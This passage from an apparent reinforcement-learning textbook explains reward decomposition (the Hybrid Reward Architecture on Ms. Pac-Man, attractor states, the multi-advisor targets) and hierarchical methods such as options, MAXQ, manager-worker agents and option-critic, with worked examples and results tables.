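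Kropotov used the Sarsa design to play a simplified version of the shooting game Doom, with separate learners for jobs such as fighting, navigating and collecting items. The agent played reasonably well but not perfectly. The proof of optimality applies to learners that store their values in tables, but this agent used approximations, which Kropotov thinks may have been too simple for some of the subtasks.

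The proof also conflicts with the reason for splitting the reward. The arbitrator's next move can depend on everything on the screen, so a learner that receives only the positions of Ms. Pac-Man and one pellet cannot predict that a ghost will make the arbitrator turn her round. To evaluate the shared policy accurately, the learner would need the full state, and its table would then be as large as the one the designer wanted to avoid.

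### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

In 2017, van Seijen and colleagues gave up the guarantee of optimal play to keep the learners small. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) starts by writing the game's reward as a sum of n parts:

R_env(s, a, s′) = R_1(s, a, s′) + R_2(s, a, s′) + … + R_n(s, a, s′)

There are infinitely many ways to do this. Van Seijen and colleagues recommend one in which each part depends mainly on a few features of the game. Each part has its own value function Q_k, called a head because the value functions can share the lower layers of one network. The agent takes the action with the highest sum:

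Q_HRA(s, a) = Q_1(s, a) + Q_2(s, a) + … + Q_n(s, a)

In training, each head has its own target y_k, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the total of the squared gaps (y_k − Q_k(s, a))². The researchers tried two targets. The first is the Q-learning target, applied to each part separately:

y_k = R_k + γ max Q_k(s′, a′)

The second replaces the maximum over the possible next actions with their average, where |A| is the number of actions:

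y_k = R_k + γ (1/|A|) Σ Q_k(s′, a′)

With the first target, a head learns how much of its own reward the agent would collect if that head chose every later move, and with the second, if every later move were random. Neither target depends on the other heads, so a head needs only the features that affect its own reward. All the heads can learn at once from the same play.

An agent can choose useful moves by the values of random play. A random walker is likely to reach a nearby pellet sooner than a distant one, so the values rise towards the pellet. Van Seijen and colleagues found that learning these values gave good, though generally not optimal, play in many navigation games.

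### Collecting fruit

The researchers first tested HRA on a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible fruit sites. Each episode starts with fruit on five of the sites and the agent in a random position. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each fruit it eats, and the episode ends when it has eaten all five or after 300 steps.

A single table would need a row for every combination of the agent's position and the set of fruits that remain. Ten sites allow 638 sets of at most five fruits, so 100 positions give 63,800 states. A learner responsible for one site needs only the 100 positions, because its value is zero once the fruit is gone. Ten such learners need 1,000 states in total.

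Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with a DQN agent that had the same layers and connections, including the ten heads. DQN trained the sum of the heads to match the total return, while HRA trained each head on the reward from its own fruit. Both learned from random play, and the researchers tuned each method's settings separately. HRA clearly did better. It worked best with the random-policy target, and DQN with the usual target.

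The researchers then gave HRA three further pieces of knowledge, one after another:

1. They removed irrelevant inputs, so that each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was there. This improved HRA, but DQN got worse with the same reduced network. A likely reason is that the best route depends on where all the fruits are, so the correct total isn't a sum of terms that each depend on one fruit.
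2. They specified that a head's value is zero once its fruit has gone. This brought a large gain, because each head's input was now just one of 100 positions. The researchers could drop the hidden layer and store the exact values in a table.
3. They trained each head to reach its site whether or not there was fruit on it. The heads could then learn about all ten sites in every episode instead of only the five with fruit. When a site was empty, the agent ignored that head's values.

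This is good evidence that splitting the reward can speed up learning, but the task suits the method unusually well. The fruits do not interact, nothing threatens the agent, and the designer knows all the possible fruit locations in advance.

A test in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) helps to explain the gain. The researchers removed trial and error by training networks on the correct values for 1,000 states of a smaller fruit game. One network learned the number of moves needed to collect everything, another the best possible return, and a third the sum of the values of the separate fruits. An agent that knows either of the first two quantities perfectly plays much better than one that knows the third perfectly. But after training on only 1,000 states, the third network played best, because its quantity was much easier to learn, though less accurate.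 Learning was faster still when a network gave a separate value for each fruit.

### Ms. Pac-Man with and without stored moves

Microsoft's blog post about its own research, *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man*, points out that Ms. Pac-Man has plenty of rewards and hides nothing from the player. The game is hard to learn because it has an enormous number of possible situations. HRA divides the game among about 160 learners per maze, one for each pellet, ghost and fruit. Each ghost has a second learner for the short time after Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pellet, when the ghost turns blue and she can eat it.

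The agent learns how to reach places rather than objects. As it explores a maze, it creates a value function for every position it finds, estimating how soon random moves would lead there. A maze has about 400 positions, and each value function covers about 950 states, because a state includes Ms. Pac-Man's direction as well as her position. To value a pellet, the agent multiplies the value function for the pellet's position by 10, the number of points a pellet earns. For a dangerous ghost, it multiplies the value function for the ghost's current position by −1,000.

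Van Seijen and colleagues tested the agent from the game's normal start and from random points in games played by people. They also trained A3C, a standard actor-critic method, once on pixels and once on the same kind of object positions that HRA received.

| Player | Normal start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, from pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, from object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier agent on each test | 6,673 | 2,251 |
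| Human reference | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA trained for about 150 million frames and A3C for 800 million. None of these scores relied on stored sequences of actions.

A separate version of HRA did use them and reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, in fewer than 3,000 episodes. Whenever it finished a level without losing a life, it stored the sequence of actions and repeated it the next time it met that level. This works because an Atari game that starts the same way and receives the same actions always unfolds the same way. The result is therefore little evidence about splitting rewards. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer wrote that the memory "feels like a hack added on just for those scores", and that any agent could probably have used it.

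Another reviewer doubted whether HRA's performance had anything to do with splitting the reward. The scores in the table show that HRA did not need the memory to beat the human reference. But they don't isolate the effect of the split, because people also supplied a good deal by hand:

- The positions of the ghosts, pellets and fruit, along with Ms. Pac-Man's own position and direction.
- The division of the reward by object, and the weight of each kind of object.
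- A penalty for touching a ghost, which the game's score does not include.
- The decision to learn a value function for every position, with a separate set for each of the four mazes.
- A rule for rescaling the values of edible objects before adding those of the ghosts.
- Two extra heads for exploration. One gives every action a random value during the first 50 steps, and the other favours actions the agent has rarely tried.

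The agent itself learned which positions exist, where the pellets are, and how to get from one place to another. A3C's results suggest that object positions alone were not enough, but A3C did not receive the other items on the list.

Without the rescaling rule, HRA quickly reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the ghosts' large negative values outweighed the pellets' values, so the agent avoided the ghosts instead of finishing the level. The problem grew with more training because the ghost values became stronger. The researchers solved it by scaling the combined value of the edible objects to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost weight to −10. Every version with at least one of the exploration heads still passed 10,000 points in training, well above the best earlier agent's 6,673.

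### Why an agent can stand still forever

The Q-learning target has a more basic flaw, which Laroche and colleagues illustrate with an example. The agent stands at a junction with a wall to the south and one fruit two steps along each of the arms leading north, east and west. The discount factor is 0.9, and each learner values its own fruit as if that learner would choose every move after the next one.

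If the agent steps north, it can eat the northern fruit with its second move, so that fruit is worth 0.9. The other two fruits are now three steps away, so each is worth 0.9³ = 0.73. If the agent walks into the wall instead, it stays at the junction and loses one move. Each of the three fruits is then worth 0.9² = 0.81.

| First move | Sum of the three learners' values | Best return the agent can really get |
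|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.43 | 1.69 |
| Enter an arm | 0.90 + 0.73 + 0.73 = 2.36 | 1.88 |

The agent therefore stands still. It faces the same choice on the next move, so it never eats anything.

The error comes from adding up plans that the agent cannot carry out together. After a wasted move, one learner would go north, another east and the third west, and the sum counts all three fruits as if the agent could go all three ways at once. The agent actually has to visit the arms in turn, so it can eat the fruits with its second, sixth and tenth moves, for a return of 0.9 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. The sum overestimates both options, but it overestimates standing still by more because the learners' plans conflict most there.

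The agent needs the maximum of a sum, but the Q-learning target gives it a sum of maxima. The sum of maxima is never smaller, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every learner.

Random moves do not solve the problem. If the agent steps into an arm by chance, going on to the fruit totals 2.31 and returning to the junction totals 2.43, so it goes back. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water. Unlike the donkey, whose options are equally good, this agent prefers to do nothing.

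Lowering the discount factor γ can help. Standing still totals 3γ² and entering an arm totals γ + 2γ³, so the agent moves if γ is below 0.5. Laroche and colleagues also proved that a game has no attractors if γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), provided that its moves are predictable, the agent can always undo them, and no rewards are negative. For a game with four actions, this limit is one third. A γ that low makes the agent short-sighted, because a fruit that takes ten moves to reach is then worth only about 0.00005.

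The random-policy target avoids attractors without lowering the discount factor. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the learners' values add up to the correct values of random play in the whole game. In the example with three arms, entering an arm then has a value of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for standing still. After one step into the arm, going on to the fruit has a value of 1.17, compared with 0.65 for turning back.

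The agent cannot get stuck in this example, because always taking the action with the highest value under some policy gives at least as high a return as following that policy. A random walker would eventually eat some fruit, so its expected return is above zero, while standing still forever earns nothing.

However, an agent that does better than random play can still play badly, particularly near danger. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent avoids a bridge because a random walker would probably fall off, even though the agent could walk straight across. HRA had difficulty finishing levels for a similar reason. Its ghost values measured how easily a randomly moving Ms. Pac-Man would run into a ghost.

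### Predicting the joint choice

Laroche and colleagues, who call the learners advisors, proposed a third target:

y_k = R_k + γ Q_k(s′, a*)

Here a* is the action with the highest total in the next state. Like the learners of Russell and Zimdars, each advisor evaluates what the agent as a whole would do. If every advisor receives the full state, the agent reaches the optimal policy. One of the NIPS reviewers had suggested the same change to HRA.

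If an advisor receives only part of the state, it has to estimate the joint choice from that part, and the proof no longer applies. To see how much this matters in practice, Laroche and colleagues tested the three targets in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 76 positions. Each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. The reward is 1 for eating a fruit and -10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. The game has about 10^28 states, but the advisor for a fruit needs only the agent's position and whether the fruit is still there.

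| Later moves that each advisor expects | Discount factor | Result in Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best moves | 0.9 | Goes to the centre and stays there until a ghost comes close |
| Its own best moves | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random moves | 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely eats all the fruit |
| The joint choice, as estimated by the advisor | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

So attractors are a practical problem, at least in mazes. The agent with a discount factor of 0.4 learned slightly faster than the one that estimated the joint choice, and finished about 20 moves sooner. Discounting later rewards so heavily did it little harm because going to the nearest fruit is close to the best strategy in this game.

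That advantage disappeared when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten moves away is worth 0.0003, which noise easily hides. The agent that estimated the joint choice did better even when the variance of its noise was 100 times as large. Its learning also converged in every experiment, although this isn't guaranteed. These results make the third target the best default, with the random-policy target as a simpler choice for games with little danger.

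Laroche and colleagues proved that attractors cannot occur if no action is worse for any advisor than waiting one turn. Scheduling problems can meet this condition, because work on one job need not undo progress on another. Games about moving around usually don't, because moving towards one object often means moving away from another.

Newer methods still add values together. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) trains an agent to reach a sequence of intermediate goals. Its critic estimates the value of one goal at a time and adds up the results, so a small network can handle a sequence of any length. The sum is exact if, as the paper assumes, rewards add up and the agent can reach each goal independently of the others.

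### How much each part should count

When the parts of the reward come directly from the game's score, the score sets their relative sizes, but a designer who adds a part has to decide how much it should count. One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether HRA's ghost penalty of 1,000 could just as well have been 500 or 2,000. Van Seijen and colleagues describe their figure as a fair balance between gaining points and staying alive, but HRA still needed the rescaling rule.

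In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) studied this problem with a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a 5 by 5 grid. The full game has 15,625 states, while a learner for the food and a learner for the wolf need 625 each. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, an agent that added up Sarsa values did much worse, because the wolf learner's values now dominated the sum even though each learner's preferences were the same as before.

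Their solution is an arbitrator that learns which learner to put in charge in each state. It never adds the learners' values, so their scales don't matter, and its performance did not drop when the researchers changed the wolf rewards. But the designer has to write a separate reward for the arbitrator. The arbitrator may also need the full state, which would undo much of the reduction in table size.

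Another option is to rank the subtasks by importance. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) transforms the subtasks so that their values can still be added while the more important ones take priority. The designer then has to supply a ranking instead of exact weights.

### Whose understanding the split records

HRA does surprisingly well on the tests for an internal goal described earlier. Anyone can read how much each pellet contributes to a decision. Setting a pellet's weight to zero would stop that pellet from influencing the agent, and the weight refers to an outcome, eating that pellet. But the researchers built these goals in. The agent did not infer from its score that pellets are worth eating or that the game consists of separate objects.

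What the agent learned is still useful. HRA has values for reaching every position it has found in a maze, so if a pellet appeared somewhere new, it could go there without relearning the route. The corridor agent failed when its key moved. However, HRA's designers still have to tell it which things are worth reaching.

HRA also reached its high score with limited knowledge of the game. After eating a power pellet, Ms. Pac-Man can eat the four ghosts for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, or 3,000 in total. HRA values the pellet only at the 50 points it earns directly, and values the ghosts as food only once they have turned blue. No head represents that eating the pellet makes the ghosts edible, and no head predicts where a ghost will go next, because the agent uses only the ghost's current position. A sum of separate heads leaves out relations like these unless the designer builds them into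 one of the heads.

Splitting the reward does not correct a misspecified one either. If the parts add up to the same total, the best way to maximise it stays the same, so the boat in CoastRunners would still earn the most reward by circling the lagoon.

The names of the parts can also mislead. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system for explaining trained agents, uses a language model to divide an agent's reward into parts and give each a short name, based on the reward function's code and a description of the task. These names describe what the designer rewarded, not what the agent uses to predict that reward. In Pong, a learner labelled "points won" could still predict its reward from the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

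Restricting what each learner can use makes such shortcuts less likely. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training robots, estimates the value of each part of the reward using only the actions that can affect that part. This prevents a learner from crediting an action that merely happened at the same time as a reward. But it works only if the restrictions reflect what actually causes the reward.

The NIPS reviewers disagreed about how much this reliance on people matters. One complained that specifying the subtasks by hand is not in the spirit of general learning methods. Another saw the ease of adding such knowledge as one of HRA's main benefits. Both points are fair. Building in knowledge of pellets and ghosts makes sense if the aim is a good Ms. Pac-Man player, but the agent's score is then poor evidence that it could have worked out what they are for.

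Reward decomposition also works only if the reward has parts. In the corridor with the key, the only reward comes from opening the door, so there is nothing to split. Fetching the key is a separate step, but an agent can learn it separately only if that step has its own reward or end condition.

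## Splitting the task into skills and subgoals

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a task into stages, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. A lower level learns a skill for each stage, and a higher level learns which stage to attempt next.

### Actions that last several steps

The standard way to describe such a skill is as an option. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) defines an option by three parts: the set of states where it can start, the policy it follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. In the corridor, "fetch the key" could start in any cell when the agent doesn't have the key, move left, and stop once the agent has it. "Open the door" could start whenever the agent has the key, move right, and stop when the door opens.

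The higher level chooses an option as if it were a single action, then waits for it to stop. If option o starts in state s, runs for N steps and stops in s′, the Q-learning update becomes

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(N−1) r_N + γ^N max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here r₁ to r_N are the rewards the agent receives while the option runs. The value of the next choice is discounted by γ^N because N steps have passed.

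From cell 1, "open the door" takes four moves and earns a reward of 1 on the last, so at γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9³ = 0.73. From the start, "fetch the key" takes two moves and earns nothing, so it is worth 0.9² × 0.73 = 0.59. These values match those in the move-by-move table. But the higher level makes only two decisions per game, so if both options already work and the learning rate is 1, the value reaches the start in the second successful game instead of the sixth.

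Options can also help an agent explore, and it may be able to reuse them in other tasks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks. Finding good options takes play and computation, which is worthwhile only if the agent uses them enough afterwards. And since the best possible play can always be achieved with single moves, options can't improve on it, but limiting an agent to a fixed set of them can put it out of reach. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot a lot of learning, but it won't open a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

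### How MAXQ divides a value

MAXQ is an early method for learning a whole hierarchy of subtasks. The designer writes down the subtasks, says when each one ends, and lists which smaller subtasks or single actions it may use. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, splits the value of each choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

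Here i is the subtask in progress and a is the smaller subtask or action that comes next. V(a, s) is the agent's expected reward while it carries out a. C(i, s, a), the completion value, is its expected reward from the end of a until i is finished, discounted back to when a began.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid that has to collect a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to another. Every action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. Suppose the passenger is one move to the north and the destination is seven moves further on. With the pick-up and the drop-off, the trip takes ten actions, so without discounting it is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ builds up this value from the bottom row of the table:

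| Subtask in progress | What comes next | Worth of that step (V) | Worth of what follows (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip | Get the passenger | −2 | 12 | 10 |
| Get the passenger | Drive to the passenger | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Drive to the passenger | Move north | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The total in each row equals V in the row above. MAXQ divides a value among successive stretches of time, whereas reward decomposition divides it among objects. The stretches all fall under a single policy, so their values add up without the conflicts that left the fruit-collecting agent standing still.

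Each subtask can also ignore much of the game. The taxi problem has 500 states, but driving to a marked place depends only on the taxi's position and the target, which have 100 combinations. The agent can use the same driving skill to collect the passenger and to deliver them. Dietterich found that MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when its subtasks ignored irrelevant details. When they didn't, it did no better than an earlier hierarchical method, which suggests that the hierarchy helps largely by letting each subtask ignore those details.

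The resulting policy can fall short of the best one in two ways. The designer's hierarchy may rule out the best play, as with the stuck door. Or the hierarchy may allow the best play, but the agent misses it because it solves each subtask without regard to what comes next. Dietterich illustrates the second problem with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal in the next room. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts five moves from the upper door and three from the lower one. To complete the subtask "leave the room", it takes the nearer door and reaches the goal in nine moves, although the other route takes seven.

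Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each part is the best possible given the parts below it. The designer can correct the robot's choice by adding a reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one, but this requires knowing the values that the agent was supposed to learn. Letting the agent reconsider at every step, instead of finishing each subtask, can also improve play but requires learning values in more states. Dietterich accepts the weaker policy in MAXQ because a subtask learned without regard to its context is easier to reuse.

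### Managers and workers

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces another design to a 1993 paper by Dayan and Hinton on feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set goals and workers carry them out. In modern versions, the manager picks a subgoal every c steps, such as a position for a robot to reach. The worker chooses the individual actions and gets more reward the closer it comes to the subgoal. The manager gets the reward that the task itself gives during those c steps.

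Rewarding a worker for reaching subgoals set by a manager gives it frequent feedback even when the task itself rarely gives a reward, and one worker can learn to reach many subgoals. But the two levels learn at the same time. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) explains that the worker's assignments keep changing, while the manager's choice of the same subgoal leads to different results as the worker improves. A subgoal that failed early in training may have been a good choice that the worker could not yet reach. HIRO, a manager-and-worker method from 2018, deals with this by relabelling old experience with a subgoal that fits what the worker actually did.

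### How much subgoals can save

In the earlier game of 12 correct moves with four choices each, random play needed 4^12, or 16.8 million, attempts on average. If the agent also gets a reward after every fourth correct move, and starts each stretch of four moves from the last subgoal it has mastered, each stretch takes 4^4 = 256 random attempts on average. The whole game then takes about 3 × 256 = 768 attempts, roughly 22,000 times fewer. At 15 moves a second, this is just over a minute of play instead of 17 days.

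So large a saving depends on several assumptions:

- The subgoals lie on the route to the final reward. A subgoal that leads elsewhere adds attempts and brings the agent no closer.
- They are evenly spaced. With stretches of two, two and eight moves, the agent needs 16 + 16 + 65,536 attempts, so the longest stretch determines nearly all of the cost.
- Something detects when the agent has reached a subgoal.
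- How the agent reaches one subgoal doesn't spoil its chances of reaching the next.
- The agent can get back to its last subgoal reliably. If every mistake sends it to the start, it has to replay up to eight moves before it can try anything new.

If the agent replays mastered moves perfectly, replaying brings the total to only about 4,100 moves, or four and a half minutes. But an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time gets through eight mastered moves without a mistake on only 54% of its attempts. It therefore needs to limit its experimenting to the parts of the task where it has not yet succeeded.

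Two levels aren't strictly necessary for this. An agent with a single Q-learning table and the same extra rewards could also learn the game one section at a time, provided it explored in the right places.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is the standard Atari test of such methods. In the first room, the player must climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key, which earns 100 points. Taking the key to a door earns 300 more. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that plain DQN scored 0 on this game and that the best earlier deep agent averaged 4.16.

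The h-DQN agent has two networks. The upper one receives the screen and picks an object to reach, such as a ladder, the key or a door. The lower one receives the screen with the target's location marked on it and chooses the joystick actions. The lower network gets a reward when the player's character reaches the target. The upper network learns only from the game's score. For the first 2.3 million steps, the upper network picked targets at random so that the lower one could learn to reach them. Both networks then trained together for another 2 million steps.

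The agent learned to reach easy targets such as the middle ladder first and the key later. By the end of training, it scored about 400 points per episode, enough for the key and one door. The lower network's exploration rate depended on how often it succeeded at each target, which let it combine reliable replay with local experiment, as the 12-move game requires.

The researchers supplied the possible subgoals by building an object detector for the game and counting a subgoal as achieved when the agent touched an object. The agent learned how to reach the objects and which ones led to points. Kulkarni and colleagues say that playing the whole game would require automatic object discovery, short-term memory and the ability to interrupt an option, among other things. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied a later subgoal method to the same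 game, but again only to the first room.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a game that needs no object detector, a chain of six states. The agent starts in state 2 and the game ends in state 1. Moves to the left always work, while moves to the right work half the time. The agent earns 1 if it has visited state 6 before the end and 0.01 otherwise. Q-learning ended up earning only 0.01. An agent that could choose any state as a subgoal averaged about 0.13, out of a best possible average of 0.21. The subgoals gave no hints about the solution, so the gain came from trying to reach states for their own sake.

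Using separate rewards for the two networks offers some protection against a fault described earlier, in which an agent stayed on a ladder because it was rewarded for getting close to the key. In h-DQN, only the lower network is rewarded for reaching the ladder. The upper network's reward is still the score, so it gains nothing by choosing the ladder repeatedly. The lower network is also more flexible than DQN, because its target is an input that can change during play. But that input only marks a location and contains no information about what a key is for.

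Agents without subgoals of this kind later did far better on the game. Go-Explore (Uber AI Labs, 2019) keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. Its first version returned by reloading a saved copy of the game, so it didn't have to replay anything. Agent57 (DeepMind, 2020) gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. At the start of each episode it chooses from a set of policies that differ in how much they explore and how far ahead they look, not in the subtask they perform. It was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including this one.

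Both agents' results show that the game's main difficulty is exploration, and that an agent can overcome it without a designer specifying the key as a subgoal. But both agents used billions of frames, compared with little more than 4 million steps for h-DQN, so subgoals may still help when training is limited.

### Exploration or structure

If exploration is the main difficulty, a hierarchy might help only because it makes an agent explore better. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while "flat" agents, which have only one level, made almost no progress.

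The researchers then trained a flat agent on experience that came 70% from its own play and 30% from a hierarchical agent's. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the plain maze, as long as it learned from the sum of several rewards at a time instead of one. A flat agent could therefore learn these tasks once another agent had found the useful experience.

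The researchers then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. One method switched at intervals between an agent that pursued the task and an agent that headed for random places. Another switched at random among five agents that all pursued the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Keeping to one behaviour for several steps usually worked much better than switching at every step, so designers may want agents to explore in longer stretches, with or without a hierarchy.

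Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to these tasks and to hierarchies that choose a subgoal at fixed intervals. They did not test whether skills carry over to new tasks, where a hierarchy might help more.

A later result shows that exploration cannot fully explain the advantage of hierarchical agents. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and never explore. In a large maze, a hierarchical agent reached its goal 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat agent that learned its values in the same way. The flat agent struggles because a distant goal gives very little guidance about the next move. At a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 500 steps away is worth about 0.007, and wasting one step lowers that by less than 0.0001, a difference that estimation errors easily hide. For a subgoal ten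 steps away, a wasted step lowers the value by about 0.009.

Yet an agent can benefit from subgoals in training even if it never chooses one when acting. Zhou and Kao trained a single policy for distant goals to imitate a policy for nearby subgoals, giving more weight to subgoals that brought the agent closer to its destination. In the largest maze with the four-legged robot, this flat policy succeeded 73% of the time, against 65% for the hierarchical agent. With a simulated humanoid in a maze of the same size, the flat policy succeeded 35% of the time and the hierarchical agent 12%. The flat policy matched or beat the hierarchical agent on most of the tasks where agents received positions and velocities instead of images.

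### Skills learned from the reward alone

Naming subgoals by hand takes work and assumes the designer understands the game. Bacon and colleagues' option-critic method instead learns the options from the task's own reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy, when to end it, and which option to pick next, all to increase the same return.

The stopping rule depends on an option's advantage, which is the value of continuing with it minus the value of choosing again. If the advantage is negative, training makes the option more likely to stop. In a small grid of four connected rooms, the options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as important. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the option-critic agent recovered faster than agents without options.

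Option-critic with eight options beat the original DQN on three of four Atari games, the exception being Ms. Pac-Man. When it had only two options in Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. This split is easy to interpret, but a person would instead divide the game into tasks such as shooting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing for air.

Options learned in this way tend to collapse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two forms of collapse, in which either options shrink to a single action or one option grows to cover the whole task. In both cases, the agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with extra components. Options shrink because of the stopping rule. Continuing with one option can never be worth more than being free to pick the best option at every step, so training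 for return alone keeps pushing options to stop.

Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to the advantage, so that an option nearly as good as the best one keeps running. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) develops the idea into a deliberation cost, which penalises the agent for switching options. A new option then has to beat the current one by a margin, as *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains. The designer has to choose this margin, and if it is too large, the agent may never switch from its first option.

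*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) is the most critical examination of option-critic so far. Liu and Jing returned to the four rooms, where more options had seemed to help because skills lasted longer than single moves. To test this, they forced every option to stop after each move, so no skill could last longer than that. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal, with attempts cut off at 1,000. In the middle columns every move gives a reward of −1, and in the last two the only reward is at the goal.

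| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop after every move | No exploration inside options | Exploration added halfway through training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

Going from one option to eight made the agent about eight times faster whether or not the options could last, so lasting skills were not the reason. Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a flaw in how each option learned. The original settings multiply every update by 250, so an option settles on the first action that looks slightly good and rarely tries others. In a typical option, about 60% of states were stuck on a wrong action. Adding options did not change that figure, but the extra options served as backups, reducing the chance that every option was stuck in a given state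 from 59% to 4%.

When the researchers made the options take a random action 10% of the time in the second half of training, a single option solved the task in 55 steps, and adding more options no longer helped. They switched off these random actions for the final test, so the gain came from what the agent had learned.

Each comparison rests on 350 training runs, so this is strong evidence about the four rooms. It is weaker evidence about Atari, where Bacon and colleagues had already noticed their options becoming too rigid and added a penalty to discourage this. Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer, which uses discovered options, was competitive with DreamerV3 on Atari.

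### Choosing subgoals that the worker can reach

In manager-and-worker agents, subgoals rarely shrink to a single step, because the designer usually fixes how long each one lasts. The weak point is the manager's choice of subgoal. Srivastava and Jerath's method, S3, trains a third network to predict the range of places where the worker might end up after ten steps, given its current state and subgoal. The manager loses reward when that range is wide. In their example, the manager would choose a hallway junction that the worker reaches consistently over a narrow doorway that it sometimes misses.

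S3 was compared with HIRO and with HRAC, which restricts the manager to subgoals within the worker's reach. Each agent had five training runs of 5 million steps.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross it | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Push a block aside to clear the way | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Walk through a maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

The gain is large on the task where one clumsy push can make success impossible. The differences on the other two tasks are well within the variation between runs. Predictable subgoals reduce the problem but don't solve it, since S3 fails more than half the time even on the first task.

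Rewarding predictability could teach the worker to stand still, since standing still is perfectly predictable. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this on the block-clearing task and found that the worker's end points moved closer to the subgoal as training went on. In the maze, setting a new subgoal every 10 steps worked best and every 20 did comparably well, but learning became unstable at intervals of 50 steps or more.

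### How the failures show in training

A designer can rarely tell from the score alone which part of a hierarchy has failed. They can learn more by recording which subtask is running, how long it lasts, and how it ends.

| Failure | What the records show |
|---|---|
| A subgoal is too far away | Success at that subgoal stays near zero while earlier ones improve |
| A subgoal does not lead to the reward | The worker succeeds more and more often but the score stays flat |
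| A subtask ends too easily | Subtasks keep succeeding, yet the episode runs to its time limit |
| Each subtask ignores what comes next | Every subtask looks efficient, but the whole route is longer than necessary |
| Options shrink | The average option length falls towards one step |
| One option takes over | The same option runs from the start of an episode to the end |
| Options commit too early | Each option nearly always picks the same action in a given state, even when that action is poor |
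| The manager cannot rely on the worker | The same subgoal from the same place leads to widely scattered end points |

Dietterich gives an example of a subtask that ends too easily. Suppose the robot in the two-room maze can also move west, and the designer counts the second room as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot returns to the first room, leaves it again, and loops forever. Counting the second room as finished only when the robot reaches the goal prevents this loop, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

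Some failures do not show up even in these records, because the score rises and the options look varied. In the four rooms, the agent with eight options reached the goal quickly although most of each option was faulty. Liu and Jing exposed the faults by forcing the options to stop after every move and by giving a single option more exploration. Designers can run the same two checks on any agent with learned skills before crediting the skills for its score.

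## Writing the subtasks down for the agent

A designer programs a game's reward, but the agent usually receives only the resulting numbers. If a task has two stages, the agent has to discover this by trial and error, even if the designer knew it from the start. Several methods instead write the stages down in a form the learning software can use.

### A reward machine for the corridor

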